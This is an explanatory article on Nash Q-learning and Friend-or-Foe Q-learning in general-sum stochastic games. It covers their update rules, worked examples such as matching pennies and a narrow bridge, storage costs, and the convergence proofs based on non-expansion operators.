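# Nash Q-learning and Friend-or-Foe Q-learning in general-sum stochastic games: definitions, convergence guarantees and computational cost

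## Stochastic games, joint-action Q-values and equilibria

Nash Q-learning and Friend-or-Foe Q-learning are algorithms for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Both extend Q-learning, which lets a single agent find its best course of action without knowing in advance how its environment works. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman first published Nash Q-learning in 1998, and the journal version, *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, appeared in 2003. Michael Littman proposed Friend-or-Foe Q-learning in 2001 as a reinterpretation of Nash Q-learning. Both algorithms are meant for agents whose interests may partly conflict, and they draw about equally on game theory and machine learning.

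### Q-learning with one agent

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. At each step the agent observes the current state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The probability of each next state depends only on s and a, not on earlier states or actions.

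The agent's objective is to maximize its discounted return. This is the sum of its future rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s,a), for every pair of state and action. This Q-value estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After each step the agent changes a single entry:

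Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ]

The bracket adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action b in the next state, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards that sum. If the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best Q-value in the next state is 10, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the bracket is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the new estimate is 5.5. The agent doesn't need to know T or R, because it samples both by acting.

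Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that with probability 1 these estimates converge to the true optimal values, provided that rewards are bounded and two further conditions hold:

- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For every state-action pair, the learning rates α₁, α₂, α₃, … used at successive trials of that pair satisfy Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞.

Endless exploration is a strong requirement, but Watkins and Dayan point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less, because rewards and transitions are random. The learning rates must have an infinite sum, or the estimates might stall before they reach the right values. The sum of their squares must be finite, or random fluctuations in the rewards might never average out. The choice αᵢ = 1/i meets both conditions, while a constant rate of 0.1 fails the second and leaves the estimates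 fluctuating indefinitely.

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary deck of cards, each recording one step of experience: state, action, next state, reward and learning rate. Replaying the cards according to certain rules defines an artificial decision process whose optimal values exactly equal the agent's current Q-values. As the deck grows, the artificial process approaches the real one, so the Q-values approach the real optimal values. The proof requires that every card describe the same environment and that the Q-values be stored in a table. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, still reports no global convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning algorithms outside tabular settings.

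### Why an agent cannot simply ignore the others

The simplest way to apply Q-learning with several learners is to leave the algorithm unchanged, so that each agent i keeps a table Q_i(s,a_i) over its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) argue in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this is unsound because the return from an action depends on what the other agents do, which the table leaves out, and because the maximum over an agent's own entries no longer gives a sensible value for the next state.

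Matching pennies illustrates the difficulty. Two agents each show Heads or Tails, and agent 1 wins a dollar from agent 2 if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. If agent 2 shows Heads with probability p, agent 1 earns an average of 2p − 1 from Heads and 1 − 2p from Tails. At p = 0.8 these averages are 0.6 and −0.6, so agent 1 learns to show Heads. Agent 2 then does better with Tails and moves towards it. Once p falls to 0.2, agent 1's two averages have swapped, and both values in its table are wrong. The old and new cards in Watkins and Dayan's deck now describe different environments.

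If agent 2 had kept p = 0.8, agent 1 would have faced an ordinary Markov decision process and the 1992 theorem would have applied. The problem arises because both agents learn at the same time. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting non-stationarity as invalidating the basic framework of most single-agent theory. Rawat describes a simulated economy in which taxpayers learn how much to work while a planner learns what taxes to set. Each side's learning changes the other's decision problem, so the designers had to phase in labour costs and taxes to keep the training stable.

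Independent learners may still succeed, but the single-agent convergence proof does not apply to them, and for a long time little other theory did. *Decentralized Q-Learning* (2015) reported that no analytical results existed for standard Q-learning in games with several states. Researchers have since proved convergence for modified independent learners in special classes of game. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) lists several such results, including work by Sayin and colleagues from 2021 and by Chen and colleagues from 2023, both for two-agent zero-sum games. Nash Q-learning and Friend-or-Foe Q-learning instead include the other agents' actions in the Q-table.

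### Stochastic games

That requires a model with the other agents in it. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, supplied one, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the first general dynamic model of a game. A stochastic game, or Markov game, is a tuple

(n, S, A₁, …, A_n, T, R₁, …, R_n, γ)

with the following parts:

- n is the number of agents and S the set of states;
- A_i is the set of actions open to agent i, and a joint action a = (a₁, …, a_n) is one action for each agent, taken at the same moment;
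- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R_i(s, a) is the reward that agent i receives, so every agent has a reward function of its own;
- γ is the discount factor.

A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a matrix game, which is a one-shot game fully described by a payoff table, or a repeated game if play continues. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, present stochastic games as the merger of the two. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, had in mind firms that compete for a market over many periods, where their current strategies and chance together determine the competitive situation in the next period. Each firm has to weigh its current profit against its future position.

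The relationship between the agents' reward functions greatly affects what an agent can learn. In a zero-sum game, two agents' rewards always add up to zero. Matching pennies is the usual example. In the tables here, agent 1 chooses the row, agent 2 chooses the column, and each cell lists agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
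| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a common-payoff game all agents receive the same reward, so they have nothing to fight over and only need to coordinate. Two robots carrying a table must leave by the same door, and the left door saves them time:

| Two robots | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

General-sum games place no restriction on how the rewards relate, which makes zero-sum and common-payoff games special cases. Most general-sum games mix common and opposed interests. Two friends want to spend the evening together, but agent 1 prefers the concert and agent 2 the match:

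| Two friends | Concert | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Match | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

### Nash equilibrium

A single agent in a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy. In a game, an agent's best policy depends on what the other agents do. In matching pennies, for example, Heads is the best choice against one opponent and the worst against another. Choosing by a fair coin toss helps because an opponent cannot exploit it. A randomised (or mixed) strategy σ_i assigns a probability to each of agent i's actions, and its payoff is the expected payoff.

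A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. If u_i is agent i's expected payoff and σ_−i stands for the strategies of everyone else, the condition is

u_i(σ_i, σ_−i) ≥ u_i(σ′_i, σ_−i) for every agent i and every alternative strategy σ′_i.

In matching pennies the only equilibrium has both agents showing Heads half the time, and both then expect 0.

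Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many agents and actions has an equilibrium. One set of strategies, with one strategy per agent, "counters" another if each agent's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other agents' strategies in the second. The sets that counter a given set form a convex region, and the map from each set to its countering sets has a closed graph. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields a set that counters itself, which is an equilibrium.

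Nash added that all equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the agents the same expected payoffs, but that this need not hold in general. A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, since any pair of strategies is an equilibrium if every payoff is 0. Only the value is unique, so Bowling and Veloso's statement that a zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium is too strong. The two friends' game has three equilibria with different payoffs. Both go to the concert (payoffs 2 and 1), both go to the match (1 and 2), or each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. In the third equilibrium they often miss each other, and each has an expected payoff of only 2/3.

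### Stationary policies and what exists in a stochastic game

In a stochastic game, a strategy can depend on the entire history of play. A stationary policy π_i makes agent i's action probabilities depend only on the current state. When all agents follow stationary policies, the value V_i(s) is agent i's expected discounted return starting from state s. The policies form a stationary Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its value in any state by changing only its own policy.

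When the equilibrium policies are stationary, it is enough to check deviations to other stationary policies. If everyone else's policy is stationary, the remaining agent faces a Markov decision process, where some stationary policy is already optimal, so the agent gains nothing by using the history of play. MIT's *Stochastic Games Supplement*, a set of lecture notes, accordingly states the equilibrium property against history-dependent deviations too. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, add that this kind of equilibrium, which they call Markov perfect, is desirable because it never relies on threats that an agent would not wish to carry out.

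A stationary equilibrium always exists when states and actions are finite and γ is below 1. Shapley proved this in 1953 for two-player zero-sum games, and Fink extended it in 1964 to general-sum games with any finite number of players. Fink first holds all policies fixed and finds the best values each agent could achieve against the others. These values are well defined because they are the fixed point of a contraction, a map that shrinks the distance between any two inputs by a fixed factor below 1 and so has exactly one fixed point. Fink then takes the set of policies that attain these values and, as Nash had done, applies Kakutani's theorem to find policies that are all best replies to one another.

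The proof shows that an equilibrium exists, but it does not construct one or show that it is unique. Bowling and Veloso note that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose a game has ten states, each with the two friends' payoffs, and chance alone decides which state comes next. The friends can play any of their three equilibria in each state independently, so the game has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 stationary equilibria.

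### The stage game and the common update

Q-learning can now take the other agents into account. Agent i's Q-value for a joint action a in state s is its expected return if the agents play a once and then follow some agreed set of policies:

Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′)

The Q-table grows quickly with the number of agents because it needs an entry for every joint action in every state. Five agents with four actions each have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions per state.

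For a fixed state s, Q₁(s,·), …, Q_n(s,·) are the payoffs of a one-shot matrix game, the stage game at s. These payoffs include discounted future rewards, so an action with a lower immediate reward can still be the best one in the stage game. Under Fink's equilibrium condition, a set of stationary policies is an equilibrium exactly when, in every state, the action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game defined by the values of those same policies. This reduces the infinite-horizon problem to a collection of one-shot games linked by the values V_i.

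Shapley had already turned the zero-sum version of this idea into a procedure. Start with arbitrary values, build the matrix game at each state, replace the state's value by the value of that game, and repeat. Bowling and Veloso observe that this is nearly identical to value iteration, the classic method for solving a known Markov decision process, with the maximum replaced by the value of a matrix game. It needs T and R. A learning agent has neither, so it substitutes the reward and the next state it has just observed, as Q-learning does:

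Q_i(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s,a) + α [ r_i + γ V_i(s′) ]

Nash Q-learning and Friend-or-Foe Q-learning both use this update. Agent i must observe the joint action, and if V_i depends on the other agents' payoffs, it must also observe their rewards and keep Q-values for them. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) cites these requirements as evidence that most rules of this type are closer to methods for computing an equilibrium than to what self-interested agents would naturally do.

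The update still needs a value operator, the rule that turns the stage game at s′ into the single number V_i(s′). With one agent, the operator was the maximum. With several, it could be the payoff at a Nash equilibrium, the payoff at the best joint outcome, or the most the agent can guarantee itself, and these values can differ widely. Even the Nash payoff may not be unique. If the stage game at s′ has the two friends' payoffs and γ is 0.9, the term γV₁(s′) in agent 1's update is 1.8, 0.9 or 0.6, depending on which of the three equilibria the agents use.

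## The update rules: Nash-Q, Friend-Q and Foe-Q

Nash-Q, Friend-Q and Foe-Q use the same update except for the value operator, which maps a stage game's payoffs to its value. Rawat notes that this operator is the only nonlinear step in Nash-Q. The same is true of Friend-Q and Foe-Q.

### Minimax-Q, the zero-sum forerunner

In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adapted Q-learning to two-player zero-sum games. Since the best policy depends on the opponent, Littman judged each policy by how it does against the opponent that is worst for it. The resulting algorithm, minimax-Q, replaces the maximum in Q-learning with

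V₁(s) = max_π min_a₂ Σ_a₁ π(a₁) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)

where π ranges over agent 1's mixed strategies. For each π, the minimum finds agent 2's most damaging reply, and the maximum then selects the π with the best worst case. The result is the minimax value, the most that agent 1 can guarantee itself. The formula only has to consider single actions as replies, because the payoff against a randomised reply is an average of the payoffs against single actions, and an average is never below its smallest term.

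Agent 1's own randomisation does matter. In matching pennies, either fixed choice has a worst-case payoff of −1, while a fair coin toss raises the worst-case expected payoff to 0. Littman's test game, a simplified soccer match on a 4-by-5 grid, has positions where a defender can block any deterministic attacker indefinitely, so the attacker must choose randomly between standing still and moving to be sure of an opening. In games with alternating turns, such as checkers, neither side has to guess the other's current move, so the simpler rule max_a₁ min_a₂ Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) is enough.

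Minimax-Q repeats the following steps:

1. In state s, the agent picks an action at random with a set probability (0.2 in Littman's experiments). Otherwise it draws one from its current strategy for s.
2. It observes the opponent's action, its own reward r and the next state s′.
3. It moves Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) towards r + γV₁(s′), using the value it has stored for s′.
4. It solves the stage game at s again, now with the changed entry, and stores the new strategy and the new V₁(s).

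Step 4 requires solving a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Littman multiplied the learning rate by 0.9999954 after every step, which took it from 1 to 0.01 over a million steps. This schedule suits a run of fixed length. If it continued forever, it would violate Watkins and Dayan's condition that the learning rates sum to infinity, because rates that shrink by a constant factor have a finite sum (here about 217,000).

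Minimax-Q needs only one Q-table because agent 2's payoffs are the negatives of agent 1's. If the opponent has only one action, the minimum has no effect and the rule is ordinary Q-learning.

### Nash-Q

In a general-sum game, agent 1's Q-table contains no information about agent 2's payoffs. Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave the learner a second table for the other agent. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* (Hu, 1998) describes the setting, in which neither agent knows the other's payoff function in advance, but each sees the other's reward after every step and can use it to estimate the other's Q-values.

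With a table for every agent, the learner has a complete stage game at each state and can compute a Nash equilibrium (σ₁, …, σ_n) of it. The value operator is agent i's expected payoff in that equilibrium:

V_i(s) = Σ_a σ₁(a₁) ⋯ σ_n(a_n) Q_i(s, a)

After each step, a Nash-Q agent does the following:

1. It observes the joint action a, every agent's reward r₁, …, r_n and the next state s′.
2. It takes the entries for s′ from all n tables as a matrix game and finds a Nash equilibrium of that game.
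3. It computes the equilibrium payoffs V₁(s′), …, V_n(s′).
4. For every agent j, including itself, it moves Q_j(s, a) towards r_j + γV_j(s′).

Suppose that two drivers reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and that the Q-values at that state are these:

| Narrow bridge | Give way | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both agents give way, each gets 6, but this isn't an equilibrium because either could get 7 by going instead. The stage game has three equilibria. In the first, agent 1 goes and agent 2 gives way, for payoffs of 7 and 2. In the second, the roles and payoffs are reversed. In the third, both agents randomise. If agent 2 gives way with probability q, agent 1 expects 6q + 2(1 − q) from giving way and 7q from going. These are equal at q = 2/3, where both come to 14/3, or about 4.67. The game is symmetric, so in this equilibrium each agent gives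 way with probability 2/3 and expects 14/3.

Nash-Q therefore assigns this state a value of 7, 14/3 or 2 for agent 1, depending on the equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues observe that the operator's usual notation, Nash_i, implies that there is only one Nash payoff. They argue that Nash-Q is a nondeterministic procedure when applied to all general-sum games. To make it deterministic, a designer has to add a rule for choosing among equilibria, and every agent has to use the same rule. If each agent instead computes its values from the equilibrium it likes best, both use 7, although no equilibrium gives both of them 7. Rawat warns that such mismatches can keep the Q-values from converging.

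In some games the choice of equilibrium matters less or not at all. With one agent, the equilibrium payoff is the maximum over its actions, so Nash-Q is Q-learning. In a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria have the same payoffs, so Nash-Q is minimax-Q. In a common-payoff game the best joint action is always an equilibrium, though rarely the only one. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Lu and Yan, 2020) describes Team-Q, which Littman proposed for this case in 2001 and which uses the maximum over joint actions. It reports that Littman saw both Team-Q and minimax-Q as special cases of Nash-Q. For Team-Q this holds only if the agents always select the best equilibrium.

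### Friend-Q and Foe-Q

A Nash-Q agent works out what the others will do from their payoffs. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, replaced that calculation with an assumption. A Friend-Q agent assumes that the others will help it get its best outcome:

V_i(s) = max_a Q_i(s, a)

This is the operator of ordinary Q-learning, except that agent i maximises over everyone's actions as if it controlled them all. A Foe-Q agent assumes that the others will do it as much harm as they can. With two agents, its operator is that of minimax-Q:

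V₁(s) = max_π min_a₂ Σ_a₁ π(a₁) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)

Foe-Q and minimax-Q use the same formula and differ only in what it means. An opponent that minimises Q₁ is pursuing its own interest in a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game it may have to reduce its own payoff to do so. Foe-Q does not account for this because it does not use the opponent's payoffs. Shoham and colleagues consider minimax-Q no longer well motivated in general-sum games, and think it more informative to treat Friend-or-Foe Q-learning as two algorithms, each for its own class of games.

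At the narrow bridge, Friend-Q gives both drivers a value of 7. Agent 1's 7 comes from the cell where agent 1 goes and agent 2 gives way, and agent 2's comes from the opposite cell. The drivers cannot both get 7, because the two payoffs in any cell add up to at most 12. If each driver chooses its action from the cell where it gets 7, both go and both get 0.

Under Foe-Q, if agent 1 gives way with probability p, its expected payoff is 7 − p when agent 2 gives way and 2p when agent 2 goes. Since 2p is the smaller of the two for every p between 0 and 1, agent 1 maximizes its worst-case payoff by setting p = 1, which guarantees it 2. The same reasoning applies to agent 2, so Foe-Q gives both drivers a value of 2 and has both give way. Each then receives 6, three times that value.

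An agent's payoff in any Nash equilibrium of a stage game lies between its Foe value and its Friend value. It cannot exceed the Friend value, because an expected payoff is an average of entries in the agent's table. It cannot fall below the Foe value either, or the agent could gain by switching to its minimax strategy. For the stage games used so far, agent 1's values are:

| Stage game | Foe | Nash | Friend |
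|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two robots | 2/3 | 2/3, 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Two friends | 2/3 | 2/3, 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Narrow bridge | 2 | 2, 14/3 or 7 | 7 |

In matching pennies, the Friend value of 1 is much too high because Friend-Q assumes that agent 2 will lose on purpose. The two robots share one payoff, so they can achieve their Friend value of 2 together.

### More than two agents

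With more agents, some can be friends and others foes. Littman's general rule covers every such mixture. Agent i counts as one of its own k friends, whose actions are x₁, …, x_k, and the l foes have actions y₁, …, y_l, with k + l = n:

V_i(s) = max_π min_y Σ_x π(x₁, …, x_k) Q_i(s, x₁, …, x_k, y₁, …, y_l)

The friends choose π to maximize agent i's value, and the foes choose their joint action y to minimize it. If every agent is a friend, there is no minimum to take and the best π puts all its weight on the best joint action, which gives Friend-Q. If all the other agents are foes, the rule is Foe-Q, with those agents acting as a single opponent.

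In Lu and Yan's version of the rule, each friend randomises separately, so π is a product of k independent strategies. Ryu, Shin and Park (2021), in *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, say that the rule treats any n-player game as a two-player zero-sum game with a larger action set, which implies that the friends act as a single player and can coordinate their random choices. The two readings agree when there is one friend or no foes, but can differ otherwise.

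Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 each pick the left or the right door. Agent 1 earns 1 if agent 2 picks the same door and agent 3 picks the other one, and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 regards agent 2 as a friend and agent 3 as a foe. If the friends share a coin toss that agent 3 can't see, they both go left or both go right with equal probability, and agent 1's value is 1/2. If they toss separate coins and go left with probabilities p and q, agent 3 can hold agent 1's payoff to the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these two numbers is p(1 − p)q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4, half of what the shared toss gives. With separate coins, the problem also contains products of unknown probabilities, so an ordinary linear program no longer solves it.

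The value of the door game to agent 1 depends on how it labels the other two agents, even when its payoff table stays the same. The value is 1 if agent 1 regards both as friends, but 0 if it regards both as foes, because agents 2 and 3 can always pick the same door.

### One update under each operator

Suppose that a joint action has just led to the narrow bridge with no immediate reward, that agent 1's old estimate for that joint action is 5, and that γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. Under Friend-Q the new estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 7) = 5.13. The other operators change only the 7:

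| Operator | V₁(s′) | r + γV₁(s′) | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q | 7 | 6.3 | 5.13 |
| Nash-Q, agent 1 goes | 7 | 6.3 | 5.13 |
| Nash-Q, both randomise | 14/3 | 4.2 | 4.92 |
| Nash-Q, agent 2 goes | 2 | 1.8 | 4.68 |
| Foe-Q | 2 | 1.8 | 4.68 |

Friend-Q raises the estimate and Foe-Q lowers it after the same experience. The difference is small after one update but grows with repeated updates. If the joint action always led to the bridge and the values there stayed the same, the estimate would approach the value in the third column, which is 6.3 under Friend-Q and 1.8 under Foe-Q.

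Other algorithms use other operators in the same update. Shoham and colleagues describe one by Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier, in which an agent counts how often the others have chosen each action and maximises its expected payoff against those frequencies. If agent 2 has given way half the time, agent 1 expects 4 from giving way and 3.5 from going, so the value is 4. Amy Greenwald's correlated-Q uses a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a joint action at random and privately tells each agent its part, and no agent gains by disobeying. Lu and Yan list four versions of correlated-Q with different rules for choosing among these equilibria. In the version that maximises the sum of payoffs, the mediator tells both drivers to give way half the time, and otherwise tells one to go and the other to give way, picking each driver equally often. Each driver then gets 5.25 on average,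 which is more than the 14/3 they get by randomising separately, but they need the mediator.

### What each agent observes and stores

All these agents must observe the joint action, but they differ in what else they need:

| Algorithm | Rewards observed | Tables per agent | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Its own | 1 | A two-player zero-sum game |
| Nash-Q | Everyone's | n | A rule for choosing an equilibrium |
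| Friend-Q or Foe-Q | Its own | 1 | A label, friend or foe, for every other agent |

Seeing everyone's rewards is the hardest requirement to meet. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) lists it and access to the joint action space among the strong assumptions behind Nash-Q's convergence to equilibria. In Fink's example of firms competing for a market, a firm can usually see its rivals' prices but not their profits. It could run Friend-Q or Foe-Q on that information, but not Nash-Q.

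A Friend-or-Foe agent instead needs to be told which agents are friends and which are foes, because it doesn't infer this from the rewards. The labels are obvious in a match between two teams, but neither fits the two drivers at the bridge, who are partly friends and partly foes. Ryu and colleagues later built the friend-or-foe idea into an algorithm that uses neural networks, which also assumes that each agent knows its allies and enemies in advance.

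If n agents have different numbers of actions, one table has |S| × |A₁| × ⋯ × |A_n| entries, where |S| is the number of states, and a Nash-Q agent needs n times as many, according to *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022). If every agent has |A| actions, a table has |S|·|A|^n entries. As *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) points out, storage grows linearly with the number of states, polynomially with the number of actions, and exponentially with the number of agents.

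Littman's soccer game is small by this measure. Two players stand on different squares of a 20-square grid and one of them has the ball, which makes 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. Each player has five actions, so there are 25 joint actions and a minimax-Q or Foe-Q table has 19,000 entries. An ordinary Q-learner that ignores its opponent needs 3,800, and a Nash-Q agent would need 38,000. The number of agents makes a much bigger difference. With 100 states and five actions per agent, one agent has to store:

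| Agents | Joint actions per state | Friend-Q or Foe-Q | Nash-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 625 | 62,500 | 250,000 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1,562,500 | 9,375,000 |

An independent Q-learner would have 500 entries in every row. Nash-Q's extra tables take up memory but need no extra experience, because each step updates the same entry in all n tables. If six Nash-Q agents start from the same values and use the same learning rates and equilibria, they duplicate each other's work, each computing and storing the same six tables.

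## Why Friend-Q and Foe-Q always converge

All of these tables start out wrong, and each update passes some of the error in the next state's entries to the entry it changes. Whether the errors die out depends on the value operator. Littman published minimax-Q in 1994 without a convergence proof. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recalls that convergence seemed likely, but he could not prove it until Csaba Szepesvári helped him work out sufficient conditions. He later learned that Shapley's 1953 procedure already came with a convergence proof for agents that know the transitions and rewards. The remaining task was to prove convergence for an agent that learns from one sampled step at a time.

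### The non-expansion theorem

Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, treated the maximum in Q-learning as one operator among many. Their model covers ordinary Markov decision processes, two-player games, and decision processes in which the agent plans for the worst case. The value operator has to be a non-expansion, which means that for any two stage games with payoffs Q and Q′,

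|V(Q) − V(Q′)| ≤ max_a |Q(a) − Q′(a)|

If no payoff changes by more than 0.3, the value of the game can't change by more than 0.3 either.

Discounting then turns the whole update into a contraction. Let H be the map that replaces every entry of one agent's table with the exact average of its update target:

(HQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(Q(s′,·))

Suppose two tables differ by at most D in every entry. The rewards are the same for both, so they cancel. The values of any next state differ by at most D, because V is a non-expansion, and averaging over next states cannot increase that difference. After multiplying by γ, the updated tables differ by at most γD. H therefore has exactly one fixed point, Q*, and applying H repeatedly converges to it from any starting table. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 shrinks to at most 9, then 8.1, and is below 1 after 22 rounds.

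A learning agent cannot apply H because it works from samples, each of which changes a single entry. Littman and Szepesvári addressed this with a theorem that reduces asynchronous convergence (one entry at a time) to synchronous convergence (all entries together). *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) used a theorem of this kind to analyse several algorithms, including Q-learning for Markov games and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning.

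The simpler, synchronous algorithm keeps the next-state values in the update fixed. Each Q-table entry is then a running average of random targets with a constant mean, and it converges to that mean under Watkins and Dayan's learning-rate conditions.

In the real algorithm the next-state values change during learning, but if every entry is within D of Q*, the targets are on average within γD of it. Each update gives weight 1 − α to the old error and weight α to an error of at most γD, plus noise that averages out. After enough updates, every entry is within little more than γD of Q*, and the same argument applies again with this smaller bound.

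The Q-values therefore converge to Q* with probability 1 under Watkins and Dayan's conditions, except that the agents must now try every joint action in every state infinitely often.

### Why the maximum and the minimax value qualify

Let Q and Q′ be two stage games whose payoffs differ by at most D.

For the maximum, every joint action a satisfies Q(a) ≤ Q′(a) + D ≤ max Q′ + D, so max Q ≤ max Q′ + D. Swapping Q and Q′ gives max Q′ ≤ max Q + D, so the two maxima differ by at most D.

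For the minimax value, fix a mixed strategy π and a foe action y. The probabilities in π add up to 1, so

Σ_x π(x) Q(x,y) ≤ Σ_x π(x) Q′(x,y) + D

This holds for every y and every π, so it still holds after taking the minimum over y and then the maximum over π on both sides. Repeating the argument with Q and Q′ swapped completes the proof. The same argument works when x is a joint action of several friends and y a joint action of several foes, so the proof covers every mixture of friends and foes.

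Neither proof depends on the other agents' payoffs, so Friend-Q and Foe-Q converge in every general-sum game with finitely many states and actions. Nash-Q needs extra conditions to converge because the Nash payoff is not always a non-expansion.

### Convergence whatever the others do

The other agents' strategies do not appear in H either. They affect which joint actions are played and how often, but not the values the entries move towards. Melo and Ribeiro (2007), in *Rational and Convergent Model-Free Adaptive Learning for Team Markov Games*, state that in common-payoff games the Q-values converge regardless of the policy that generates the experience.

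The condition that every joint action keeps occurring is harder to meet than it was for a single agent, because an agent can try all its own actions but can't make the others try theirs. For example, in a one-shot version of the narrow bridge, a Foe-Q agent might start with all entries at 10 and meet a driver who always gives way. The agent learns that giving way earns 6 and going earns 7, but its two entries for an opponent who goes stay at 10. It therefore computes a minimax value of 7 and plans to go, although it can guarantee itself only 2, and going earns 0 against a driver who also goes. In his retrospective, Littman reports a related criticism of his soccer experiments. An uncooperative opponent may confine a minimax-Q agent to a small part of the state space, and the agent may then play very badly elsewhere.

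An agent that converges to the same values whatever the others do doesn't adapt to them. Suppose the other driver almost always gives way but goes just often enough for the agent to learn the whole table. A Foe-Q agent learns the correct minimax strategy and always gives way, earning about 6 when it could earn about 7. A Friend-Q agent that meets a driver who nearly always goes will keep going too, and will usually get 0 instead of 2. Rawat calls an algorithm rational if it learns a best reply to opponents whose policies have settled, and classifies minimax-Q as convergent but not rational. Ordinary Q-learning is rational but not convergent, and Rawat's survey lists no algorithm that is both in all general-sum games.

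### When the limit belongs to an equilibrium

A table of numbers can converge without describing anything that the agents could jointly do. Littman identified two kinds of equilibrium for which the learned values do describe joint play:

- In a coordination equilibrium, every agent gets the highest payoff that any joint action could give it.
- An adversarial equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent loses if the others deviate in any way.

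Both definitions carry over to stochastic games, with policies in place of strategies and discounted returns from every state in place of payoffs. Littman's 2001 paper then has these theorems:

1. Friend-Q and Foe-Q converge.
2. If the game has a coordination equilibrium, Friend-Q learns the values of a Nash equilibrium. If it has an adversarial equilibrium, Foe-Q does. Both statements hold whatever the other agents do.
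3. The policy that a Foe-Q agent learns earns at least the learned values, whatever the other agents do.

The first theorem places no condition on the payoffs. The second, which places its conditions on the game itself, can be proved directly from the definitions of the two limits. A Friend-Q agent's values converge to the highest return it could get if it controlled every agent, and a coordination equilibrium gives each agent that return.

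Let v be an agent's return in an adversarial equilibrium. The agent can guarantee itself v by playing its equilibrium strategy, since no deviation by the others can hurt it. It can't guarantee itself more, because the others can hold it to v by playing their equilibrium strategies. So v is the minimax value that Foe-Q learns.

Shoham and colleagues instead define the "Friend" class as games whose Q-values have a globally optimal joint action throughout the run of the algorithm, and the "Foe" class as games whose Q-values have a saddle point throughout. Nash-Q's convergence proof needs conditions of this kind, which Hu and Wellman found were violated by stage games in both of their test environments, but Friend-Q and Foe-Q converge without them. Suppose that agent 1 in the two robots' game starts with an estimate of 5 for Left-Right, agent 2 starts with 5 for Right-Left, and all other entries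 start at 0. No joint action is best for both agents in that initial stage game, but both tables still converge to the true payoffs, and Left-Left is then best for both.

Checking the reward table of each state is also not enough to show that a game has a coordination equilibrium. Consider a game in which two agents in a hallway each choose a door, left or right, with no immediate reward. If both choose left, they move to a room where agent 1 receives 1 at every step and agent 2 receives nothing. Otherwise they move to a room where these rewards are reversed. Every reward table has a joint action that is best for both agents, because all the rewards in the hallway are 0 and the agents have no choices to make in the rooms. But with γ = 0.9, a room is worth 10 to the agent it favours, so each agent's Friend value in the hallway is 9, and only one of them can get it. The game therefore has no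 coordination equilibrium, which can be seen only in the stage game that includes future rewards.

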